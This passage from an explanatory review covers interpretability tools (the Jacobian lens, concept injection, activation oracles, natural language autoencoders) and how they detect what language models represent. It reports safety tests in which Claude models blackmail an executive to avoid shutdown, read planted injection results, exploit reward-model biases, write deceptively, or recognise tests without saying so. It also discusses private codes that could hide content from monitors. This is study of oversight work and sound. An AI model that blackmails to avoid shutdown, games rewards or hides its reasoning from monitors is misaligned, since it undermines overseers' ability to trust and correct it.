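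Swapping an activation's weights on the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions turns a weight of 3 on "Soccer" and 0.5 on "Rugby" into 0.5 on "Soccer" and 3 on "Rugby", and leaves everything outside these two directions the same. Asked to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer" without the swap and "Rugby" with it.

The researchers then tested whether the rest of the activation had the same effect. For each concept, they took the activation produced by a request to talk about it, subtracted the average for other concepts, and split the result into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they scaled both parts to equal strength, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

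This result is partly built into the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output. Tasks that use the same information in different ways provide a better test. The researchers showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar across eight passages.

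A model can also move information into a reportable form when a question requires it. To break lines at the right width, a model has to track how many characters they contain. While Sonnet 4.5 was continuing a passage, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So when a probe finds the count while a model is writing, the model may still be able to state it if asked.

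A single edit to a concept does not always affect every use of it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full set of tests, which also covered months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and worst for number words, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in directions that the lens misses.

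### What survives without the J-space

The researchers also removed the ten strongest token directions at every position across a range of layers. They left in place the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking its answer directly. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell almost to zero. The model's summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

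The model could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, extract answers from a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before, but it did much worse on trivia questions without answer options. The studies of unstated facts found a similar gap between recognizing and producing an answer, although here the exam and trivia questions also differ in content.

Performance on school math dropped much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

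### Content that could be said but isn't

The lens sometimes finds content that the model doesn't mention in its text. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for news about interpretability research and received fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them without comment. The lens returned "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading them, which suggests that the model had recognized an attempt to manipulate it. Nanda says this explanation would not have occurred to him on a first reading, and he considers the lens most useful for suggesting such hypotheses.

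Showing that unspoken content affects behavior is harder. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The researchers removed directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 of 180. Nanda points out that the intervention may have changed the model's behavior simply by keeping it from writing that it was in a test. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the unspoken content from that of the missing text.

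### Changing behavior by training what a model would say

If a model's silent reasoning uses the same directions as its speech, training it to say something in a given situation should also change how it acts there when nobody asks it to say anything. The researchers tested this with counterfactual reflection training. They started Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10,000 tasks, stopped each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"

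To produce the training answers, the researchers gave the same model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act. The model wrote a short reflection that applied the relevant principles to the task. They then deleted the principles from the prompt and trained the model only on the reflection. They did not ask it to reflect in any of the later tests.

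In the first test, the model had to summarize work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and planted one instead. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In the second, role-play instructions contained a hidden deceptive aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to increase fees. The deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

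After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the readouts before the model replied. Removing 176 related directions raised the trained model's dishonesty score on the first test from 0.07 to 0.22, but left the untrained model's at 0.25. On the second test, removing 63 directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so the removal reversed only part of the gain from training.

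Nanda considers the training result weak evidence for the researchers' account, because several other theories could have led to the same experiment. For example, training on text about honesty might make a model more honest in many ways. The removal experiment is more specific because it links most of the gain on the first test to directions that the lens identifies.

### Injected concepts and self-knowledge

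Concept injection tests whether a model can report something that is in its activations but not in its prompt. Researchers told Sonnet 4.5 that someone might have implanted a thought and asked what it noticed. As the model processed the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning" to its activations. Across 100 concepts, the model named the right one in more than half of trials at the best injection strength. It did not insert "lightning" elsewhere in its reply, so the injection did more than make the word more likely throughout.

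The reports seem to depend on a small set of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Switching off the 1% of middle-layer heads that copied J-space content most strongly and faithfully reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%. Switching off random heads did not reduce it.

Naming an injected concept is easier than detecting the injection. When the researchers began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant", even though they had injected nothing. A correct name therefore shows that injected content can appear in the model's report, but not that the model can distinguish it from its ordinary processing. Gong, Huang and Wang note in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) that results on related introspection tasks are also sensitive to the prompt and the injection settings.

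Another test of self-knowledge is whether a model predicts itself better than another model can. The evidence so far is mostly negative. The grammar answers that Song and colleagues collected and the self-descriptions in *Strangers to Themselves* matched other models about as well as the models that gave them. Injection experiments have an advantage because a second model reading the same prompt could not tell that researchers had added "lightning" to the first. But they add one strong, artificial signal, so they provide little evidence about access to states that arise naturally.

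Being able to name a concept is also different from being able to explain a computation. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, cite earlier work in which a model's explanation of how it added numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

### Replication and the workspace comparison

Nanda and two collaborators built a Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 passages. Swaps changed what the model reported, but the effect was weak. Their tests with several languages and with spelling errors succeeded, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda says the failures could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to a less capable model.

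On questions with an unstated middle step, swapping the final answer in Qwen always worked better than swapping the middle step. The direction for "France" may partly contain the direction for "Paris", in which case swapping countries would change the capital without any intermediate reasoning. Such overlap is hard to reconcile with the results in Claude, where swaps of the middle step worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the network's depth. Despite the mixed replication, Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in a form that the lens can partly read.

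The Anthropic researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small selection of information available to many specialized processes. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop that theory, find the parallel striking but incomplete. They argue that information enters the brain's workspace all at once or not at all. After they raised this point, the Anthropic researchers gave the model blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through the model onward switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a step toward showing that the J-space has the same all-or-nothing property, but they still want a full demonstration.

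The brain's workspace can also sustain its own activity through feedback loops, while a language model passes information through its layers once per token and can loop only by writing text and reading it back. The J-space has no dedicated units, because its directions are encoded in the same numbers as everything else in the activation. This comparison doesn't settle whether a model is conscious, which is a separate question from what it can report.

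Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, writing in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, raise an objection that matters more for reportability. They accept that some representations are available for both report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form a single system. The lens picks out directions with large effects on later output, so it could group representations that influence the model in unrelated ways.

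### Concepts longer than one token

The lens can identify a concept only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. When Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in the blackmail test, one of the lens's top entries was "black", and a human reader had to guess the rest. The Anthropic researchers first addressed this with the template lens, which averages the activations that occur just before a given word in many passages. It can find "blackmail", but someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

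Gong and colleagues proposed a more flexible extension, Concept Lens, in August 2026. One of their prompts asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated middle step is "black hole". The method has three steps:

1. It takes high-ranking tokens from the Jacobian lens, such as "black", and has the model complete each one into a phrase that fits the prompt.
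2. It puts each phrase into a fixed text that tells the model to remember the concept and then states that Paris is the capital of France. The activations on this unrelated sentence, minus their usual average, provide a direction for the phrase.
3. It ranks the phrases and all single tokens together by how closely their directions match the original activation.

In tests on 2,400 prompts and five open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the right concept appeared among the top ten in at least one middle layer for 36.6% of prompts on average. The rate was 54.5% with R-lens, a variant that reads early layers better, and 21.7% with the template lens. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidates by hand, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten for 80–99% of prompts, so its main weakness is in proposing candidates.

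The model has the prompt in its context when it completes the phrases, so it might propose a concept that it can infer from the text but did not represent in the original activation. To check the ranking step, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and substituted an activation from a matching prompt about a different concept, and the ranking shifted toward that concept. Swapping the directions also brought the other prompt's answer into the top ten in 28–61% of trials, compared with less than 5% for random directions.

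Longer phrases can reveal distinctions that are missing from the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B answered "Noor is the youngest" to both a consistent and a contradictory version of a puzzle. The readout favored "youngest person" for the consistent version and "contradiction between the statements" for the contradictory one. Such examples are suggestive, but there is no independent record of what the model represented. Gong and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their main test, where a prompt may imply a concept that the model never computes, so a miss is not always an error by the lens.

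Even a perfect list of phrases from the J-space would leave out most of the activation. The Anthropic researchers also built an oracle lens by training a model to propose short phrases whose directions together approximate an activation. On Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained 31% of the variance in activations rescaled so that no direction dominated. Natural language autoencoders are designed to describe the whole activation, including the parts outside the J-space.

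## Translating activations into text and back

The Jacobian lens returns a list of words, and a person has to work out how they fit together. Researchers can also train a second language model to take an activation from the first as input and write sentences about it. Because these sentences come from the second model, they show how much of the activation can be put into words, whether or not the first model ever mentions that content.

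### Answering questions about an activation

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer open-ended questions about activations. They needed activations whose contents they already knew, so they used conversations in which an instruction gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. The model receives activations from the conversation and has to answer questions like "What is the assistant's tone?"

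Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, added more kinds of training, including yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. They tested the resulting models, called activation oracles, on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to play the game Taboo by hinting at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The oracle had trained only on activations from the original model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method based on internal states.

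In another test, they fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open-weight models correctly answered about 14% of questions about details such as that person's favorite food, up from about 5% without oracle training. The fine-tuned models correctly answered more than 80% when asked directly. A model may not retrieve someone's favorite food until a question calls for it, in which case an oracle would be unlikely to find it in activations at the name.

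Oracles can also answer correctly without detecting anything beyond the prompt's text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to text inversion, in which an oracle decodes the text near an activation and answers by paraphrasing it. An oracle may also guess from the question, for example by answering yes when asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian.

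### Rebuilding an activation from its description

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither questions nor known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several Claude models from two modified copies of each model:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token's starting vector and writes four or five short passages about it.
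2. The reconstructor reads only those passages. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that the activation came from, with a final linear step that turns its last vector into an estimate of the original activation.

If $V$ is the verbalizer, $R$ the reconstructor, $h$ an activation and $z$ its description, training minimizes the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

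The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares this error with that of always guessing the average activation $\bar{h}$:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2}$$

In a simplified example, each activation has only two numbers. The first is 3 if a claim is about sport and −3 if about music. The second is 1 if the claim is true and −1 if false. All four combinations are equally common, so the average activation is (0, 0), and guessing it gives a squared error of 9 + 1 = 10. A description that gives only the topic lets the reconstructor return (3, 0) or (−3, 0), which reduces the error to 1, for an FVE of 0.9. A description that gives only whether the claim is true leaves an error of 9, for an FVE of 0.1.

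The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because it writes descriptions by sampling tokens, so the reconstruction error doesn't directly show how to adjust its weights. In the open-weight versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes those with smaller errors more likely.

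When training started from plain copies of the model, it was unstable and the verbalizer wrote nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

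Reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs evaluated. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, this training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What the unexplained part means

An FVE of 0.7 means that one verbalizer and one reconstructor, at one layer and with descriptions of limited length, left 30% of the variance unexplained. A better pair might leave less, so 30% is only an upper limit on the loss with the best descriptions of that length, not the share of the model's representation that words are unable to express.

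The unexplained share depends greatly on the writer and the reader. Training them reduced it from 62% to 29% while Gemma's activations stayed the same. FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so a longer run might have reduced the unexplained share further.

Without a length limit, the verbalizer could in principle repeat the entire prompt, and a copy of the original model could rebuild the activation from that text almost exactly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept descriptions under 500 tokens and trained on activations from longer contexts, so a description could not contain the full text.

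Much of a high FVE can come from information about the last few words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens before each activation in Qwen3-8B. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that received the activations at 12 consecutive positions.

The layer an NLA is trained on affects what its descriptions can include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit known biases in the model that scored its answers during training. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced descriptions that mentioned scoring biases as a general phenomenon. Descriptions from NLAs trained on layers two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular habits, but not the idea behind them.

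FVE also weights each part of an activation by its variance, which may have little to do with how much that part affects behavior. In the two-number example, a reader can learn whether the claim is true only from the description that scores 0.1, not from the one that scores 0.9. Small components can have large effects in real models too, as the J-space does in Claude, and much of the variance that a description misses might have no effect on the model's behavior.

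For the same reason, FVE is a poor way to compare models. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE throughout training than the NLAs for two Haiku models, but its descriptions did best on four of five tests of whether they contained information the researchers expected to find.

### Testing for a private code

The loss does not require the verbalizer to write in English or to use words with their usual meanings. The two models could develop a private code, for example by using the order of the passages to convey numbers. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE increased. The warm start gives the verbalizer a readable style, and a penalty during training discourages large departures from it.

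Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a subtler code by altering finished descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. They shuffled the passages, paraphrased them and translated them into French. If the descriptions contained a code that relied on word order or exact wording, these changes should have lowered the FVE sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training continued. Compressing the description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did deleting contradictory claims, but both changes also removed information.

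These tests cannot detect a code that depends on content. If the verbalizer wrote about rabbits whenever the text concerned taxes, the French version would still mention rabbits, and the reconstructor could still use them. A reader could catch this by checking the original text, but can't check claims about the model's own reasoning this way. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general point in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

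### Editing a description to change a rhyme

If a description captures something the model uses, we should be able to change the model's behavior predictably by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends with "grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits.

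The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and subtracted the original version from the edited one. With $\Delta$ as this difference and $\alpha$ as the strength of the change, the new activation at the line break was

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

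When the change was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The method adds a difference to the original activation, so everything the description missed stays in place. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction is a harder test. This replacement did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the plan for the rhyme.

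The edit contained the word "mouse", so it might have made that word more likely without changing any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt (the instructions before the user's message) contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited descriptions of the activation at a single token to mention a penalty for even numbers, and added the resulting difference to that activation. This made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change of the same kind did.

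Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice but argue that the state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency toward a certain output. The behavior also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

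### Awareness of being tested

The most closely watched use of NLAs is checking whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Developers rely on tests to predict how a model will behave in real use, but a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in use. Researchers can search the model's reasoning text for remarks about being tested, but it may recognize a test without saying so.

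In one simulation, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In the example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, the model did not blackmail the engineer, and it never mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario might be a test. Yet an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this systematically, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had another model grade the NLA's description of each token. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if even one description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the automatic grader on 97% of them.

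The rule flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from ordinary use of Claude's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing tests, so the researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its text. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a rate of 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

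The blackmail test was the only one in which the model mentioned being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and in that test the NLA measure was lower than the spoken rate. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of thousands can easily miss the part where the model considers whether it is being tested. But sampling cannot explain why the NLA's descriptions showed no sign of awareness even at tokens next to where the model explicitly said it was being tested.

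The percentages are also hard to interpret because one flagged description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

Such comparisons gave the expected results. The researchers derived a direction representing being tested from the difference in activations between a prompt that announced a test and a matched prompt that did not. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised the NLA measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences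 were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would respond to the same manipulations. This matters most for capability tests such as SWE-bench Verified, where the descriptions sometimes named the benchmark but the model may only have recognized a familiar type of problem. The model still left that recognition out of its text, but this is a weaker finding than a suspicion of being watched.

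Also, the comparison is with what the model said unprompted. As with the unnamed spider, a model solving a programming problem has no reason to mention that it comes from a benchmark. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a follow-up question might reveal the same awareness. They prefer the NLA because a model answering a question can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and because its answer depends on its honesty.

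### When a description is easier to use than the text

Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B guess three facts about a document's origin: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written and an essay writer's native language. After removing documents that gave the answer away, they asked the model for each fact once from the document itself and once from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight points in the document. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and the model did better with the descriptions for almost every wording.

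Turning the document into descriptions can make its information about the author easier for Qwen3-8B to use, but cannot add to that information. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate from the documents alone, so the documents already contained the clues.

The verbalizer's advantage may come partly from training. Its warm start used Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions of about 500,000 positions in web documents, which could have taught it to comment on authors and genres. The model that answered from the text had no such training, a weakness shared by many comparisons between trained probes and untrained answers.

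### Fine-tuned models and differences between activations

Training an NLA for every version of a model would be expensive. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing NLAs still work after the model is fine-tuned, using four open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Light fine-tuning usually did little harm. The FVE rose by 0.08 to 0.12 on versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained to play Taboo, but fell by 0.24 to 0.39 on similar versions of Llama 3.3 70B when the prompts were about the game. An NLA for Qwen2.5 7B was unusable on a version of the model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code.

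Reused verbalizers can also reveal what fine-tuning added. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them without changes to 12 Taboo models. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

The result was more modest in an audit of the Haiku 3.5 version that exploited scoring biases. Anthropic reports that an AI agent with access to an NLA, but not to the training data, identified the cause of the model's strange habits in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. However, the researchers had built this NLA from the altered model itself, which had been trained on invented research about scoring biases. Some of the descriptions may therefore have drawn on knowledge of that research already stored in the verbalizer's weights.

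Describing the difference between a fine-tuned model and the original model avoids that problem if the verbalizer comes from the original model. Researchers run the same prompt through both models, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and give the result to the verbalizer. The subtraction should largely remove what the two activations share, including most of the information about the prompt.

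Verbalizers train on whole activations, so it was not obvious that they could describe the difference between two. Blasi Núñez and colleagues first tested this with word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and checked whether the description contained "queen". With activations taken at the position of the word itself, descriptions named the right word in 80–87% of cases and almost never mentioned the subtracted one. The rate was still 77–82% for analogies in which the activation for the third word ("woman" here) never produced the answer by itself.

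The team then subtracted the original models' activations from those of the Taboo models, using prompts unrelated to the game. The descriptions recovered the secret word for most of the models. They did so most often at positions before the user's message, where the activations don't depend on what the user writes. The text up to that point contains no hint of the word, so text inversion cannot explain the result. Most secret words appeared much more often in descriptions of the model that concealed them than in those of the other models. The main exception was "book", which appeared in descriptions of every model.

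Broader changes were harder to identify. Blasi Núñez and colleagues examined three versions of Qwen2.5 7B trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent tried to work out from each method's output what the training had changed, and was graded from 1 to 5. It averaged 2.67 with NLAs, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with an older method that combines several ways of reading and amplifying that change. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The NLA descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing, so the agent tended to overlook it.

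Some of the remaining loss comes from the verbalizer's training. The team trained it further on differences from six Taboo models and on word analogies, with an extra reward for naming the right word. On seven Taboo models left out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, while mentions of other models' secret words mostly stayed below 2%. For Gemma 3 12B, the share rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The further training did not change the held-out Qwen models' activations, so they must already have contained information that the original verbalizer left out of its descriptions.

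## Whether readers can trust text made from activations

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) scores well when its reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's description. But people who use an NLA to check on a model need to learn from the description what is true of the model. A description can be good enough to rebuild the activation and still mislead them.

### Swapping words without changing the score

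Suppose a verbalizer correctly writes "the user asks about trademarks" for one activation and "the user asks about copyright" for another. If it swapped the two words in everything it writes, and the reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activations, the reconstructions would be just as accurate because they would be made from the same text as before. But a person who read the swapped text would think the trademark question was about copyright.

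Denamganaï proves that the same holds for any consistent relabeling $\sigma$ of the texts. If the verbalizer $V$ applies $\sigma$ to its description of an activation $h$ and the reconstructor $R$ first undoes it, then

$$R\big(\sigma^{-1}(\sigma(V(h)))\big) = R(V(h))$$

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is therefore the same for every relabeling, but what a person learns depends on whether they read the words with the meanings the NLA uses. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that someone who takes a description at face value will learn the truth.

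The proof shows only what the score allows, and training may not produce it. The warm start and the penalty on style changes favor ordinary English, and descriptions with a higher FVE could still tend to be more truthful.

Private codes arise in at least one artificial setting. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small NLAs on texts made by filling in templates, so the correct content of every description was known. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Changing one of these false words disturbed the original reconstructor in 53–89% of cases, but disturbed a separately trained reconstructor in only 8–23%. The separate reconstructor still responded to true claims, so it was not simply worse at using the descriptions.

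### Recognizing a conversation and judging an account of it

Denamganaï uses referential games to analyze the problem. In these games, a speaker sees something and sends a message about it to a listener, who must either reconstruct what the speaker saw (a generative game) or pick it out from several candidates (a discriminative game). NLA training is a generative game, but someone overseeing a model plays a discriminative one, because they want to know which of several possible accounts is true. Training never requires a description to rule out a false account, and the verbalizer doesn't know which false accounts the reader will consider.

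To measure how well descriptions work in the discriminative game, Denamganaï built lineups from chatbot conversations, 96 for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma 3 12B. A language model wrote a short true account of one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic or what the user did. It then wrote up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. For example, it changed "reality-shifting adventure" in one true account to "time-traveling adventure" in a false version. The reader sees the NLA's description of a single activation at the end of the conversation and has to pick out the true account.

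The score is the share of rivals that the reader ranks below the true account, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. But the rivals may sound edited, which would help a reader who learned nothing from the description. Denamganaï therefore repeats each test with a description of a different conversation and calls the result the floor. The monitorability gain is the share of the distance from the floor to a perfect score that the right description covers:

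$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

An AI judge reading Qwen's descriptions scored 0.615 with a floor of 0.563, for a gain of about 12%. In an easier version of the test, which only requires identifying the conversation, the false candidates are true accounts of other conversations. The gains for Qwen were:

| Reader | Evidence | Other conversations (%) | Close rivals (%) | Close rivals, true account reworded (%) |
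|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | Transcript | 94.7 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| AI judge | Description | 73.3 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| The NLA's reconstructor | Description | 58.4 | 17.8 | 2.0 |
| Linear probe | Activation | 73.6 | 17.3 | 4.9 |

The reconstructor, used as a reader, turns the description and each account into vectors and compares them. Its gain against close rivals disappeared when Denamganaï reworded the true account, so the gain had come from the wording, not the claims. The judge's gain remained after the rewording but was small. On Gemma's descriptions, it was about 25%.

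A rough summary is enough to recognize a conversation but not to tell a reality-shifting adventure from a time-traveling one. The transcript contains those details, and the judge gained 92–100% from it across the two models. This is partly because Denamganaï kept only rivals that another judge had rejected after reading the transcript. But even a small model that checks whether one text implies another gained 63% from the transcript, so the claims were not hard to check.

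Private codes between verbalizers and the reconstructors trained with them don't explain the poor results. Gemma's reconstructor had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, but it gained as much from Qwen's descriptions, compared with close rival descriptions, as Qwen's own reconstructor did. Gemma's reconstructor had a 12-percentage-point advantage on Gemma's descriptions, but only with the original wording, and it still failed to separate most true descriptions from their rivals.

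Other ways of turning activations into text did no better. With Gemma, the judge gained 19% from an activation oracle's answers and 7% from the logit lens's words. The oracle worked at a layer it had not trained on and received only the request "Describe this text", so it might do better with specific questions.

### A cause that the descriptions leave out

Descriptions would be most valuable for questions that the transcript can't settle, such as whether a hint changed a model's answer. Denamganaï tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, which the models answered with a single letter and no written reasoning. The hint changed the model's answer in half of the prompts, and in the other half it pointed to the answer the model had already given without a hint. In both cases, the transcript shows a hint naming a letter and then the model choosing that letter.

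A linear probe on the activation just before the answer could often detect whether the hint had changed that answer. On two sets of questions, its AUC was 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma. Yet none of the 465 descriptions of Qwen's activations at that point, or the 630 of Gemma's, mentioned a hint. No reader of the descriptions gained more than 8%.

A probe could score well here without detecting any influence, just by detecting whether the hinted option was correct, because every hint that changed an answer pointed to a wrong option, while the other hints often pointed to the right one. Denamganaï therefore also tested Qwen's probe on questions from one set that Qwen had got wrong without a hint, where this shortcut doesn't help. The AUC was 0.84, but the uncertainty is large (0.67 to 0.96) because there were only 14 questions. Denamganaï had also chosen the best of nine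 token positions for Qwen's probe, which probably inflates Qwen's figures but not Gemma's.

The verbalizer's descriptions of the activation at the end of the hint echoed the hint's content, such as a request for an opinion or information obtained without permission. But they did so whether or not the hint changed the answer, so they repeated what anyone could read in the prompt and left out the hint's effect. The probe had an advantage over the readers of the descriptions because it was trained on labeled examples.

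### Which claims tend to be false

Descriptions also contain confabulation, which is fluent detail that isn't true of what they describe. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the source text states that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. Qwen's NLA correctly described the passage as giving someone's real name, but it got the name wrong, giving "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

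Broad themes are more reliable than details like these. For Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that 64% of claims about themes held up, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about other details.

Lek and colleagues had an AI judge split descriptions into separate claims and compare each with the source text. Across four released NLAs for open-weight models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76–93% of the claims. Some of these claims could still be correct, because the text may not support an accurate claim about what the model expected to come next. The descriptions were also informative, since a judge given only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a passage out of ten options 97–99% of the time.

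A false claim in a description can still improve reconstruction if it is close to the truth. Šekrst and Geld discuss a test in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed individual claims from descriptions. Removing true claims increased the reconstruction error most, and removing false claims related to the text increased it more than removing unrelated false claims. An invented name, for instance, still indicates that the passage contains a name.

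Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of confabulation stayed flat during training, though it might have been expected to fall because true claims help most. When Lek and colleagues repeated the standard training on three open models, a combined index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with FVE (correlations of 0.78 to 0.96).

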